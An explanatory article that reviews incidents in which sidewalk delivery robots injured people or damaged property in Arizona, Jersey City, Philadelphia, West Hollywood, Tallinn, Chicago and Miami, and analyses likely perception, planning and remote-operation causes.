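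### What a remote operator can prevent

Perez also sued an unidentified remote operator, alleging that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Arizona law requires a company running delivery robots to have an agent who actively monitors them and can take control.

A remote operator typically sees live video from the robot's cameras and its position on a map. The picture is narrower than a pedestrian's view, and the mobile network delays both the video and the operator's commands. If these delays total half a second and the operator takes another second to react, a robot reversing at 1 metre per second would travel 1.5 metres before responding. Perez was much closer than that when the robot changed direction, so even an attentive operator probably couldn't have prevented the first blow.

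The robot drove several feet away from a woman lying on the ground, then reversed a second time and stopped short of her. Driving away first gave anyone watching a few seconds to stop it. Either nobody was watching closely, the operator was driving and didn't see her, or the operator stopped the robot before it reached her.

Companies differ over how much supervision their robots need. Avride says its robots don't need continuous oversight, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking. Serve Robotics, which runs robots in Los Angeles and Chicago, relies on people behind the scenes, Hawkins writes in The Verge. Remote help can be slow to arrive. 404 Media had earlier reported that Starship robots at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte sometimes sat at traffic lights for up to 15 minutes, apparently waiting for someone to help them across. Starship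 had 19 robots out in Tempe on the morning of the accident, but it is not known how many people were monitoring them.

### Why a slow robot can break a bone

Speed is a poor guide to the harm a delivery robot can do, because most of the energy in a fall comes from the person's own height. Starship's remark about "extremely low speed" may well be accurate without showing that the robot could do little harm.

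Avride says its robot weighs about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), although NJDOT BPRC says the ones in Jersey City weigh no more than 55 pounds. A 68-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second has ½ × 68 × 1² = 34 joules of kinetic energy. A 70-kilogram adult whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules, or 16 times as much, so if the robot knocks someone over, most of the energy comes from the fall.

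A low robot can easily trip a person because it strikes the leg, blocking or pushing a foot while the rest of the body keeps moving. People usually recover from a trip by taking a quick step, but a robot that keeps advancing occupies the space where the foot would go. Perez said the robot hit her lower leg, and she landed on her back. At 73, she was also more likely than a student to break a bone in the fall.

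### The cyclist in Jersey City

Even a stationary robot can badly injure a cyclist, because the cyclist is moving. At about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025, Conor Shannon, a 32-year-old actuary, was riding home from work in a bicycle lane in Jersey City when he collided with an Avride robot delivering for Uber. He flew over his handlebars and suffered concussion and a broken collarbone, according to *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*, a Newsweek article published in the Miami Herald. Several reports of the crash appeared only in May 2026.

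Shannon said the robot appeared suddenly in front of him. A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that it pulled out directly into his path (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’*, 2026). The robot was already turning to finish its delivery, so she blocked it with her leg and photographed it.

The robot's departure can be explained without the motive that "fleeing" implies. A robot making a delivery will resume its route unless its software registers a collision and has a rule for what to do next. This robot's software either had no such rule or failed to register the impact. The Starship robot also drove off while Perez was still on the ground.

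Nobody has explained why the Avride robot entered the lane. If the lane was 1.5 metres wide and the robot about 1 metre long, the robot would take 2.5 seconds to clear it at 1 metre per second. A cyclist doing 12 miles per hour (5.4 metres per second) covers about 13 metres in that time, so the robot would have needed to detect cyclists at least that far away to cross safely. The software may have failed to detect Shannon at that distance, detected him but underestimated his speed, or sent the robot out when something blocked its view of him.

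Avride said it knew of the incident but could not comment on an active legal matter, and that its robots follow traffic laws. It has claimed on its website that three layers of sensors make collisions with people "out of the question". Uber did not answer Newsweek's requests for comment.

It is unclear whether Shannon has sued Uber and Avride. News 12 reported on 11 May 2026 that he was suing them, but four days later Newsweek reported that his lawyer, Adam Lederman, had not filed and planned to do so "very soon". Cortright still described the suit as planned in mid-July, and no filing appears to have been reported since.

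Lederman also suggested that this might be the first reported serious injury from a delivery robot, but Perez's spinal fracture was earlier, and another cyclist had already sued Avride in Austin, Texas. The cyclist alleged that a robot began crossing an intersection and caused a collision that seriously injured him, according to the radio station US 105. Hoodline (2025) reported that Avride denied all the allegations, blamed the cyclist's negligence and asked for a jury trial. Neither side had filed evidence at that point.

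### A turn already under way

Li Gordon-Washington was standing at a junction in Philadelphia one evening in April 2026 when an Avride delivery robot bumped into her from behind. She kicked it, and it moved towards her once or twice more. Her only injury was a scratch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026).

Avride said that the robot was "completing a turning maneuver that had already been initiated". It added that darkness was not to blame because the robot's sensors don't depend on light. Like the Moscow chess robot, the delivery robot apparently kept moving although someone was in the way. Avride didn't say whether its software had failed to detect Gordon-Washington or had detected her and continued the turn. The company said it had taken measures to make a similar incident less likely.

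### The mobility scooter in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was trying to pass a Serve robot on a pavement in West Hollywood, California. He filmed it repeatedly moving into his path and then stopping, so that his mobility scooter ran into it. The video had more than 26 million views in less than two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Some accounts get basic facts wrong, including one by Failure First, a research project on robot failures, which describes a woman in a motorised wheelchair who could not get past.

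Serve said that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". It said the robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which the company calls its fail-safe state. Chaney was accelerating to get round it at the time. He said that his scooter had malfunctioned ever since.

Chaney and Serve disagree about what happened after the stop. KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) quotes Chaney telling the media company Storyful that the robot backed into him. Serve denies that it reversed, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. Some online commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision for money, but Serve's admission makes that hard to believe, since the company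 had good reason to blame him if its data supported that.

The repeated blocking resembles two people meeting in a corridor who both step to the same side, then both step back. Each predicts the other's path from a movement the other is about to correct. People usually end this with a glance or a gesture, or one of them waits. If a robot keeps updating its prediction a moment late, it can keep moving to the wrong side.

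### Why stopping can hurt someone

Stopping is often safer for a robot than steering round someone, as with the K5, but it works less well when a person is close behind the robot or can't get round it.

Serve Robotics says its robot brakes at roughly 0.5g, half the acceleration of gravity, because pedestrians, bicycles and cars slow down at about the same rate. But two vehicles that brake equally hard can still collide if the one behind starts braking later. Suppose a robot and a scooter are both moving at 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second), and the robot cuts in 1 metre ahead and brakes. The robot stops within 0.5 metres, so the scooter has 1.5 metres left. A rider who needs a second to react would travel 2.2 metres before braking, so the scooter hits the robot at full speed.

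A stationary robot can also block a narrow pavement. Failure First gives typical widths of 5 feet (1.5 metres) for an American pavement, 3 feet for a motorised wheelchair and 2 feet for a Serve robot. Side by side, the robot and wheelchair take up the full width of the pavement, leaving no room to steer. If the robot stops in the middle, it leaves 18 inches (46 centimetres) on each side. Someone on foot can turn sideways or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair user has to wait, or turn back and find a ramp down to the road, where there is traffic.

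Where a robot stops therefore matters as much as whether it stops. A robot that merely freezes when someone comes near meets a simple safety rule but leaves a disabled person to find a way past it. Serve Robotics promises that its robots detect wheelchairs, pushchairs and other mobility aids, and will yield or leave the pavement rather than make anyone move. Chaney's experience shows that this can fail, but it is the right aim.

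### Choosing between stopping, yielding and reversing

Robot companies seldom publish their planning software, but a common design compares several possible movements many times a second. For each one, it predicts where the robot and the people nearby will be over the next few seconds. It rejects movements that bring them too close together, then chooses the one that best balances delay against clearance. A separate safety function brakes the robot if anything comes within a set distance, whatever the planner has chosen. Serve's account of the West Hollywood incident fits this design, since it says the robot tried to yield, failed, and then stopped automatically.

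Each response depends on an assumption that can be false:

| Response | What has to be true | Who is at risk if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | People can see the robot and go round it | Someone following closely, or a wheelchair user |
| Yield to one side | The person will take the other side | Someone who moves the same way |
| Reverse | Nobody is behind | Someone crossing behind, like Perez |
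| Finish the movement | The path is still clear | Someone who has since entered it |

A robot may also stop because its software can't identify what is in front of it. Serve co-founder MJ Burk Chun told a conference that one of the company's robots froze in front of a pet baby goat in Los Angeles (Fortune, 2025). Stopping was reasonable, but it blocks anyone who needs the full width of the pavement until the goat moves or an operator intervenes. In Jersey City, NJDOT BPRC photographed an Avride robot that had stopped at a crossing and was calculating whether its route was still possible. An illegally parked vehicle had blocked the dropped kerb, which a wheelchair user would also have needed.

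People also have to predict what the robot will do. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) examined 117 TikTok videos of encounters with delivery robots and 2,067 comments. It concluded that the robots needed better ways to negotiate a path with several people at once, explain unexpected behaviour and ask for help when stuck. TikTok users post what is funny or strange, so the sample shows kinds of confusion but not how common they are.

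Serve found that pedestrians judge where its robot will go by watching its wheels pivot, and the company also uses the robot's illuminated eyes as a signal. Neither would have helped Perez much, because someone behind a robot can't see its eyes, and its wheels don't need to pivot before it reverses in a straight line. A reversing alarm, like those on lorries, would at least have warned her.

### Chicago's thousand entries

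In 2025 a Chicago resident started a petition called "No Sidewalk Bots", which also asked people to describe incidents. By May 2026 it had more than 4,300 signatures and more than 1,000 entries in the incident field, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Serve and Coco Robotics operate delivery robots in Chicago under a pilot programme that the city council approved in 2022.

The 1,000 entries show that complaints go well beyond a few viral videos, but the total is not a count of confirmed incidents. People who sign a petition against robots are more likely than others to remember a bad encounter, two people may describe the same event, and nobody appears to have checked the entries against the companies' logs. The total also counts blocked doorways and injuries together, and doesn't show how many journeys passed without trouble.

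Serve's figures have the opposite bias. After one of its robots broke a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, the company said its fleet had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". Serve decides what counts as serious, and it evidently did not count Chaney's collision. Such a statement would probably never include a resident who has to step into the road to avoid a parked robot, though that resident might well fill in a petition.

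### Which causes are known

The West Hollywood case is the only one in which the operator has acknowledged a cause. The police report from Arizona State is an official record of what happened, but the officer's task was to establish whether there had been a crime, not to investigate the robot.

| Incident | Cause | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona State, 2023 | Not known; perhaps a perception error, or a misspecified goal that left out people behind | Police description of video, and a brief statement by Starship |
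| Austin, lawsuit of 2025 | Not known | Opposing claims in court |
| West Hollywood, 2025 | Situation misreading | Serve's own statement, consistent with Chaney's video |
| Jersey City, 2025 | Not known | The cyclist and one witness |
| Philadelphia, 2026 | Not known; the robot continued a turn into a pedestrian | Avride's partial explanation |
| Chicago petition, 2025–26 | Not known | Residents' unchecked reports |

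A bumper that cut the motors on contact would have kept the Starship robot from pushing on as Perez fell, and the Avride robot from bumping Gordon-Washington again. It would not have helped Shannon, who was hurt by the first impact. To protect cyclists, a robot has to wait at the kerb until its sensors have a clear view far enough along the lane, or cross only where a signal stops bicycles as well as cars.

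## The delivery robot that crossed on red in Tallinn (2026)

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus braked hard and hit it, and the bus company said that up to nine passengers were injured. The robot came from Starship Technologies, which Trudy Perez is suing in Arizona, and was being used by Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company. Starship has acknowledged that the robot misread the signal, but its explanation does not cover why nothing else stopped the robot.

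### The collision

The fullest account of the bus company's side is Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which draws on Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The company, Tallinn Transport (TLT), said the robot approached the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets from Tehnika Street, and that the bus driver and other road users noticed it. The driver presumably expected it to wait at the red light. When it didn't, the driver braked and standing passengers fell.

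A camera on the bus recorded the impact, which pushed the robot across the road, according to *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026). The Macedonian broadcaster Sitel reported that TLT published a video of the collision on social media.

The robot apparently touched none of the injured people. They fell because the bus braked too quickly for them to grab a rail, so neither a soft bumper nor a lighter robot would have protected them. The driver could have braked more gently only by risking a harder collision with a small object, and a small object on a crossing at dusk or in the dark may be a child.

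The figure of "up to nine" injuries comes from TLT. Wilkins (2026) changed this maximum to a minimum, "at least nine", in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. Nobody appears to have published a medical count. The Machine Record, a register of incidents with commercial robots, grades the harm as minor injury in its entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

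### Whether the robot left the scene

The robot left before the police arrived, according to ERR's English report, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026). "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a TLT official told ERR. TLT added that leaving an accident without meeting a participant's legal obligations may be an offence.

Starship disputes this. According to The Machine Record, the company said that the robot's own driving data showed it reaching a safe place at the roadside and remaining there for some minutes. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported that Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the robot stayed there for about ten minutes and that a support team helped get it off the road.

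Both accounts can be true if the police took more than ten minutes to arrive, but neither side appears to have published the times needed to check this. The robot's telemetry should show when it moved and whether its software or a person was driving. The robot may have left the bus camera's view within seconds.

It matters more whether anyone at Starship contacted the police or the bus driver during those ten minutes. A robot can't give a name and address, so a person has to do it. When a remotely driven taxi crashed in Tallinn in July, the operator, sitting about 15 kilometres away, was the driver under Estonian law, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. It is less clear who has a driver's duties when a robot is driving itself.

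### How software reads a pedestrian signal

To obey a traffic light, a robot has to find the right light as well as recognise its colour. A common design works like this, though Starship's may differ:

1. The software estimates the robot's position and heading, then looks up on a map where the signal for this crossing stands.
2. It calculates where that signal should appear in the camera picture and searches there for the signal head, the housing that holds the lamps.
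3. A classifier judges which lamp is lit, using its colour, its place in the housing and the shape of the standing or walking figure.
4. The software compares several pictures in a row, because a single one may catch a flickering lamp at the wrong moment.
5. If enough pictures agree on green, the planner may start the crossing.

A signal lamp 20 centimetres across, seen from 12 metres away, covers about one degree of the camera's view. If the camera spreads 1,000 pixels over 90 degrees, the lamp is about 11 pixels wide, too few to show the figure inside it clearly. The software therefore has to rely heavily on colour and position.

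Starship blamed three conditions, and each can interfere with a different part of this process.

At night the housing fades into the background, so the software can't detect whether the upper or lower lamp is lit. A camera also lengthens its exposure in the dark, so a bright lamp can overload the pixels. The lamp then appears white in the centre with a halo around it, which weakens its colour.

An illuminated advertisement behind the signal adds a second bright object to the area the software searches. If the advertisement contains green, the classifier may mistake part of it for the green lamp. Even a white advertisement may cause the camera to lower its exposure, leaving the red lamp too dim to stand out.

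A camera image records a light's direction much better than its distance, so a pedestrian signal and a vehicle signal in the same line of sight can overlap. An error of 2 degrees in the robot's estimated heading also shifts the expected position of a signal 12 metres away by about 0.4 metres, which may be enough to make the robot select the neighbouring signal. Vehicles can have green while pedestrians have red, for example because the pedestrian phase ends early to give slow walkers time to clear the road.

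These conditions explain why the robot might have failed to detect the red light, but not fully why it crossed, since a robot that can't read a signal should wait. The software either mistook another light for green or treated the absence of a visible red light as permission to cross. Starship doesn't appear to have said which. The second would be a much worse design, because a burnt-out lamp or a lorry blocking the signal could also send the robot into the road.

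Wilkins quotes Aaviksoo as saying that "exceptional situations do occur". But it is dark in Tallinn at 6 p.m. for several months of the year, and lit advertisements and closely spaced signals are common in cities. The combination may be unusual at any one crossing, but a company with thousands of robots should expect some of them to encounter it.

### How sure the software should be

Waiting costs a robot much less than crossing on red. Suppose that waiting through a green light costs 1 unit, and crossing on red costs *C* units on average. If the software gives the probability of green as *p*, crossing has the lower expected cost only when

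(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + 1).

If a wrong crossing is 10,000 times as bad as a wait, *p* must exceed 0.9999. A classifier's output often overstates its reliability, particularly in scenes unlike its training pictures. A reading of 0.9999 may then be wrong once in a hundred such scenes, so even a strict threshold gives little protection. This is a strong reason to add a second source of information that doesn't depend on the same camera picture.

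### Why a second check did not stop it

Sing Tao Daily reported that, according to Aaviksoo, no vehicle was approaching near the robot at the time, and this may have influenced its decision to cross. If so, the robot did check for traffic, but the bus was outside the area it checked or its sensors missed the bus.

A robot moving at walking pace has to treat vehicles a long way off as "near". If the road was 12 metres wide and the robot moved at 1.5 metres per second, it needed 8 seconds to cross. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 89 metres in that time, so a robot that set off after finding the nearest 50 metres empty could still meet a bus before it reached the other side.

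The driver reportedly saw the robot approaching, which suggests that the robot's sensors had a clear view of the bus, although a driver sits high enough to see over a parked car that would block a low robot's sensors. Possibly the software did detect the bus but predicted that it would stop. Planning software that has wrongly stored the signal as "green for pedestrians" may predict that vehicles will give way, in which case the traffic check repeats the error it should have caught. The check is useful only if it measures whether the bus is actually slowing down.

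Some traffic lights transmit their current phase by radio or over the mobile network. Such a feed would have avoided the camera's difficulties, because darkness and advertisements can't change the message. The robot still has to match the message to the right crossing, and the city has to install and maintain the equipment. It is not known whether this junction had such a feed.

The third possibility is the remote operator. Alkas.lt's *Estijoje siuntas pristato robotas* (2019), a Lithuanian article about Starship's robots, reported that cameras and sensors ensured the robots would cross only on green. It also quoted an assurance that an operator was always on duty for surprises such as theft. *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Starship's website as claiming that the robots are 99% autonomous.

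An operator who steps in only when a robot requests help can't correct an error the robot doesn't detect, because the robot won't send a request. Starship hasn't said publicly whether anyone was watching this robot or had approved the crossing. Constant supervision doesn't prevent every accident either. Bliq, which ran the remotely driven taxi, said its systems had worked normally and attributed the July crash to human error.

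### How many wrong crossings to expect

A very low error rate still produces wrong crossings in a large fleet. Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* gives a fleet of 2,700 robots, which Starship plans to enlarge to 12,000 by 2027. Suppose each robot meets a red signal ten times a day. That is an assumption for the sake of the example, and the true number will vary greatly between a campus and a city centre. The present fleet would then meet

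2,700 × 10 × 365 ≈ 9.9 million red signals a year.

Multiplying by an assumed error rate gives the expected number of wrong crossings:

| Chance of taking a red signal for green | Wrong crossings a year, 2,700 robots | Wrong crossings a year, 12,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 986 | 4,380 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 438 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 44 |

Most of these crossings would hurt nobody, because no vehicle would be close. If one in 20 coincided with an approaching vehicle, the middle row would give about five dangerous crossings a year for the present fleet. A traffic check that caught nine in ten of those would reduce the figure to one every two years if it failed independently of the camera, but darkness may well impair both.

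The record of past deliveries is little help in estimating how often the robots cross on red. Enterprise Estonia counts more than nine million deliveries, but a robot that crosses on red when no one is around causes no injury and probably no complaint. Starship could estimate the rate by comparing its robots' stored data from each crossing with the city's signal records.

As with robot vacuums that miss pet waste, the errors may cluster in a few places. Suppose the robots misread one signal after dark once in 50 attempts, and meet it on red ten times every evening. They would cross wrongly there about once every five days, even if the fleet had an excellent record overall. Starship routed its robots away from the Tallinn junction during its investigation, according to The Machine Record. This was sensible, but it doesn't help at other junctions with a similar layout.

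### Earlier collisions at junctions

A robot and a bus had already collided in Tallinn in April 2020. Daily Baltic reports that the robot struck the right wheel of a route 24 bus as it turned from Akadeemia Road onto Teaduspargi Street, and that nobody was hurt. Daily Baltic does not mention a red light. If the bus was turning right and the robot hit a rear wheel, they may have collided because the rear wheels of a long vehicle cut closer to the kerb than the front ones. Software that tracked only the front of the bus would have overestimated the room available.

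In the closest parallel, an Avride robot in Philadelphia entered a crosswalk against a stop signal on 13 May 2026 and collided with a truck, according to the Newsweek article in the Miami Herald, which cited the local television station WTXF. The collision damaged one of the robot's wheels.

Avride doesn't appear to have explained the collision, so its cause is not known. The company says its robots follow traffic laws, but a robot programmed to wait for green can still cross on red if its software misreads the signal. Alternatively, the robot may have started on green and moved too slowly to finish crossing, or a remote operator may have sent it across.

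### Misread signal or faulty sensor

The Tallinn case is most probably a perception error, in which the camera captured an image but the software mistook a red signal for green. However, Sing Tao Daily and 凤凰网 both report that Aaviksoo said the robot's light sensor was not working properly. If a sensor had actually broken, a hardware fault would have caused the misreading.

Both outlets relied on the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, so the remark had passed through several languages, and "not working properly" may be a loose translation of "confused by the light". The remedy also suggests a software problem. According to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* entry, Starship blamed lighting conditions for the faulty recognition and announced software changes. A broken sensor would need replacing and would give the company little reason to keep other robots away from the junction.

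The evidence for the cause is a statement from Starship, the robot's operator. It deserves some weight because Starship admitted that its robot was wrong, though blaming an advertisement is easier than admitting to a weak traffic check. Novikov, a member of TLT's management board, said the day after the collision that the police had to establish what happened. No police finding appears to have followed by early December, and The Machine Record has linked no regulatory or court document to the case.

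## Delivery robots that smashed bus shelters and one that stalled on a railway (2026)

In March 2026, two delivery robots drove through the glass walls of bus shelters in Chicago. They were moving normally, but their sensors had trouble detecting the glass. In January, a train in Miami destroyed another delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. That robot had apparently broken down, so better perception would not have got it off the tracks. Nobody was hurt in any of these crashes.

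### Two shelters in three days

On 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot named Nasir broke through a bus shelter at Grand and Racine avenues in the West Town neighbourhood. On 24 March, a Coco Robotics robot broke through another at North Avenue and Larrabee Street in Old Town.

Bayard Elfvin, who runs a construction company beside the West Town shelter, supplied security footage of the first crash. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that the robot rolled directly into a side panel. Popular Science adds that it had driven almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering. It stood still for a few moments, then backed away. Published footage of the Coco crash appears to show only the aftermath, with the robot beside a pile of glass.

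Both companies agreed to pay for the repairs. Carl Hansen, a vice-president at Coco, said this was "the first time one of our robots has collided with a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries.

Coco's million-mile figure is weak evidence of how safely a robot passes a glass shelter, because only the miles that pass such shelters are relevant. In Chicago, the two companies together logged nearly 30,000 pavement miles in 2025. If they had covered another 30,000 by late March 2026, the two crashes would amount to one per 30,000 miles, about 33 times the rate that Coco's figure suggests. Two crashes are too few for a firm estimate, and choosing Chicago because it had them exaggerates the rate.

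The city confirmed that both robots had struck the glass, and workers had replaced it by Wednesday morning. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot programme was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve. Daniel La Spata, a city councillor whose constituents had opposed expanding the robots' territory, said, "Two in seven days is not great." The programme will end in May 2027 unless the council renews it. Residents were already petitioning against the robots, and in December the city had added a category for complaints about them to its 311 service line.

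### Why clean glass registers as open space

A lidar measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back. A brick wall scatters each pulse in many directions, so some of the light returns to the sensor. Clean glass lets most of the pulse through and reflects the rest like a mirror. If a pulse fired from 2 metres away hits the pane 5 degrees off the perpendicular, its reflection misses the sensor by about 35 centimetres. Lidar therefore detects glass reliably only at close range and nearly head-on, as *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes.

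Stereo cameras, by contrast, calculate depth by matching surface details between two pictures, and clear glass has no details to match, as the robotics engineer Ashish Deelip Ghatge explains in The Food Institute's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters*. The software matches whatever is behind the pane instead.

Some sensors detect glass better than others. In *Experimental review of distance sensors for indoor mapping* (2021), the RPLidar, a common lidar, did not detect a sheet of clear glass at any distance tested and instead measured the distance to the object behind it. A Hokuyo lidar detected the glass from 20 centimetres away or more, and a Kinect depth camera from 50 centimetres.

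A robot's map can make the error worse. A common type of map divides the surroundings into small squares and keeps a score for each. When a pulse returns, the software raises the score of the square where it bounced and lowers the scores of the squares it crossed on the way, since they were evidently empty. A pulse that goes through a shelter and bounces off the building behind it therefore counts as evidence that there is no glass. Suppose a bounce adds 0.85 to a square's score and a passing pulse subtracts 0.4. If a fraction *r* of the pulses bounces off the glass, the score rises only when

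0.85 × *r* > 0.4 × (1 − *r*), which means *r* > 0.32.

If fewer than about a third of the pulses bounce back, every further scan makes the software more certain that the way is clear.

In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that bus shelters are easier to detect in winter, when they collect dirt and snow, but that a rainstorm can make the glass transparent again. Dirt helps because it scatters light. Kumar suspected that changing light and reflections had contributed to the crashes, but said it was hard to know.

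Kumar compared the crashes to the "edge cases" of self-driving cars, meaning situations that developers have not yet modelled. The term fits the particular light and weather better than the shelters, which are common on city pavements, and robotics researchers had been publishing on glass for at least a decade.

### Three sensors with a shared weakness

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said all three of the robot's sensors had missed the glass at once. He compared the design to the "Swiss cheese" model used by accident investigators.

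Extra sensors help only if they have different weaknesses. If each sensor missed one pane in 100 and the misses were independent, all three would miss the same pane only one time in a million. But if one pane in 1,000 is too clean and poorly lit for any light-based sensor to detect, a robot with three such sensors will miss at least one in 1,000. Kashani doesn't appear to have said what the three sensors were.

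An ultrasonic sensor would add another way to detect glass, because sound bounces off glass whether or not it is transparent. But it gives only a rough direction for an echo, and *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) notes that such sensors need support from cameras or lasers to detect glass reliably.

Serve first changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters. At half the speed, a robot hits with a quarter of the energy, so a pane is less likely to break. If the software gets the shelters' positions from a map, this works even when the robot can't detect the glass, but it doesn't protect a glass door that isn't on the map. The company later said it had improved how its software interprets glass and was updating its next generation of hardware, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter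 ad after shattering glass* (2026).

Josh Robertson, who started the petition, worried about what would have happened if someone had been behind the glass. The sensors might well have detected that person through the pane, but a robot programmed to stay half a metre from people could still have shattered a pane one metre in front of them.

### What the Pennsylvania study tested

Kumar is also an author of a study on detecting glass, published five months before the crashes. Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, put an infrared depth camera and an ultrasonic sensor on a 280-gram drone. Their method uses a small bright spot, or speckle, that appears in the depth image where light hits the glass at a right angle and comes straight back:

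1. The ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and the software discards depth readings from further away.
2. The software searches the rest of the image for a speckle. It checks that the spot is round, has empty space around it and persists from one image to the next.
3. It fills the empty area around the speckle with the speckle's distance, so that the pane appears in the map as a solid surface.

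The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of detections that were glass, and recall is the share of the glass that the system detected.

| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pane, approached head-on | 92% | 96% |
| Clear pane, approached 5 degrees off | 86% | 83% |
| Objects behind the pane, head-on | 92% | 80% |
| Objects behind the pane, 5 degrees off | 100% | 41% |
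| Hallway with glass on one side | 83% | 62% |
| Building floor with glass around its centre | 91% | 50% |

Removing ultrasound lowered recall from 80% to 66% in the head-on test with objects behind the pane, but made no difference at 5 degrees.

Hopkins and colleagues show that cheap, light sensors can detect glass, but their system is not ready for use on pavements. It missed half the glass in the hardest building, partly because objects stood within 10 centimetres of the panes. Stickers on the glass also prevented speckles from forming, which could be a problem at bus shelters because they often carry notices and advertisements.

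The camera's view was also only 56 degrees wide, so it could not register a speckle from a pane more than about 28 degrees off the perpendicular. A robot that veers into a shelter while driving past may well approach at a larger angle. Speed matters too, because the drone normally processed two images a second, and a robot at 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second) covers 1.1 metres between images. With a processor core to itself, the system could process ten images a second, which would cut that distance to 22 centimetres.

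### The operator in Old Town

Coco explained its crash differently. Hansen said it "was not a sensor malfunction", according to GRASP Lab. He blamed dull weather, which made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and the robot's remote operator, who chose to drive through the shelter to get past one of its posts. The operator presumably mistook the pane for a gap.

This explanation fits how Coco operates, since a person always monitors its robots, whereas Serve's mostly drive themselves. It also fits Coco's earlier denial that the robot had lost track of its position. Some people on social media had blamed a new positioning system that Coco had announced less than two weeks before and that was trained partly on images from *Pokémon Go* players.

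Someone watching a video feed can miss clean glass for much the same reasons as a stereo camera. The operator's mistake is only part of the explanation, because the robot would still have stopped if it had detected the glass and could overrule a command to drive into an obstacle. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through bus shelters, however clear the way seems. This rule is sensible because it does not depend on anyone seeing the glass.

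A similar crash may have happened in Valence. The only source appears to be OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage*, an AI-generated summary that mentions the city alongside Chicago but gives no date or operator. The location is also uncertain, because Valence is both a city in France and the French name for Valencia in Spain. The summary attributes the crashes to the robots' navigation systems and leaves out Coco's operator.

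### Fifteen minutes on the tracks in Miami

At about 8 p.m. on Thursday 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train hit a Coco robot at a level crossing in Miami. Guillermo Dapelo, who was walking his dogs, filmed the collision. He said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes and that an Uber Eats courier had called Coco to report its location, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026). The train arrived within minutes of that call.

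Knese (2026), in *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, reports a very similar collision in Fort Lauderdale on the Friday. This is probably the same event with the wrong place and date, though it could be a second collision. Many reports call the machine an Uber Eats robot because Coco delivers for that service, but Coco said the robot was not making a delivery at the time.

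Hansen blamed "a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks". Landymore's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* presents the collision as an example of how self-driving machines struggle with cities, and says the robot made no apparent attempt to escape as the horn grew louder. If Hansen is right, the collision is a poor example of that struggle, because a robot whose drive has failed can't leave the tracks even if its software has correctly identified the train.

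Coco hasn't publicly identified the part that failed. A motor or battery may have given out, or a wheel may have jammed in the gap beside a rail. A jammed wheel would mean that the robot was unsuited to the crossing, but it would not strictly be a hardware fault, because every part could have been working.

The robot's location is weak evidence that the rails contributed to the breakdown, perhaps by jolting a connection loose. If the robot worked eight hours a day and crossed the tracks four times, taking 7 seconds each time, it would spend about 0.1% of its working day on them, so only about one random breakdown in 1,000 would happen there. The evidence is weak because breakdowns on ordinary pavements rarely make the news, so reported breakdowns will tend to be in dangerous places even if the places did not cause them.

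### What the route and the rescue contributed

A stalled robot is mainly a nuisance on a pavement, but on a railway it can damage a train or force it to brake hard enough to knock over standing passengers, as happened on the bus in Tallinn. A route planner that minimises only distance or time does not account for this difference.

Hansen said in Coco's defence that its robots crossed the same tracks "multiple times a day". This shows that the crossing was usually passable, but also that the company accepted the risk of a breakdown there on every trip. A route planner could instead add a penalty for each crossing, equal to the chance of stalling on it multiplied by the harm a collision would cause. The robot would then take a bridge or serve customers on one side of the line, unless the detour was worse than the risk. It could also test its motors and battery before each crossing, although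 this wouldn't catch every fault.

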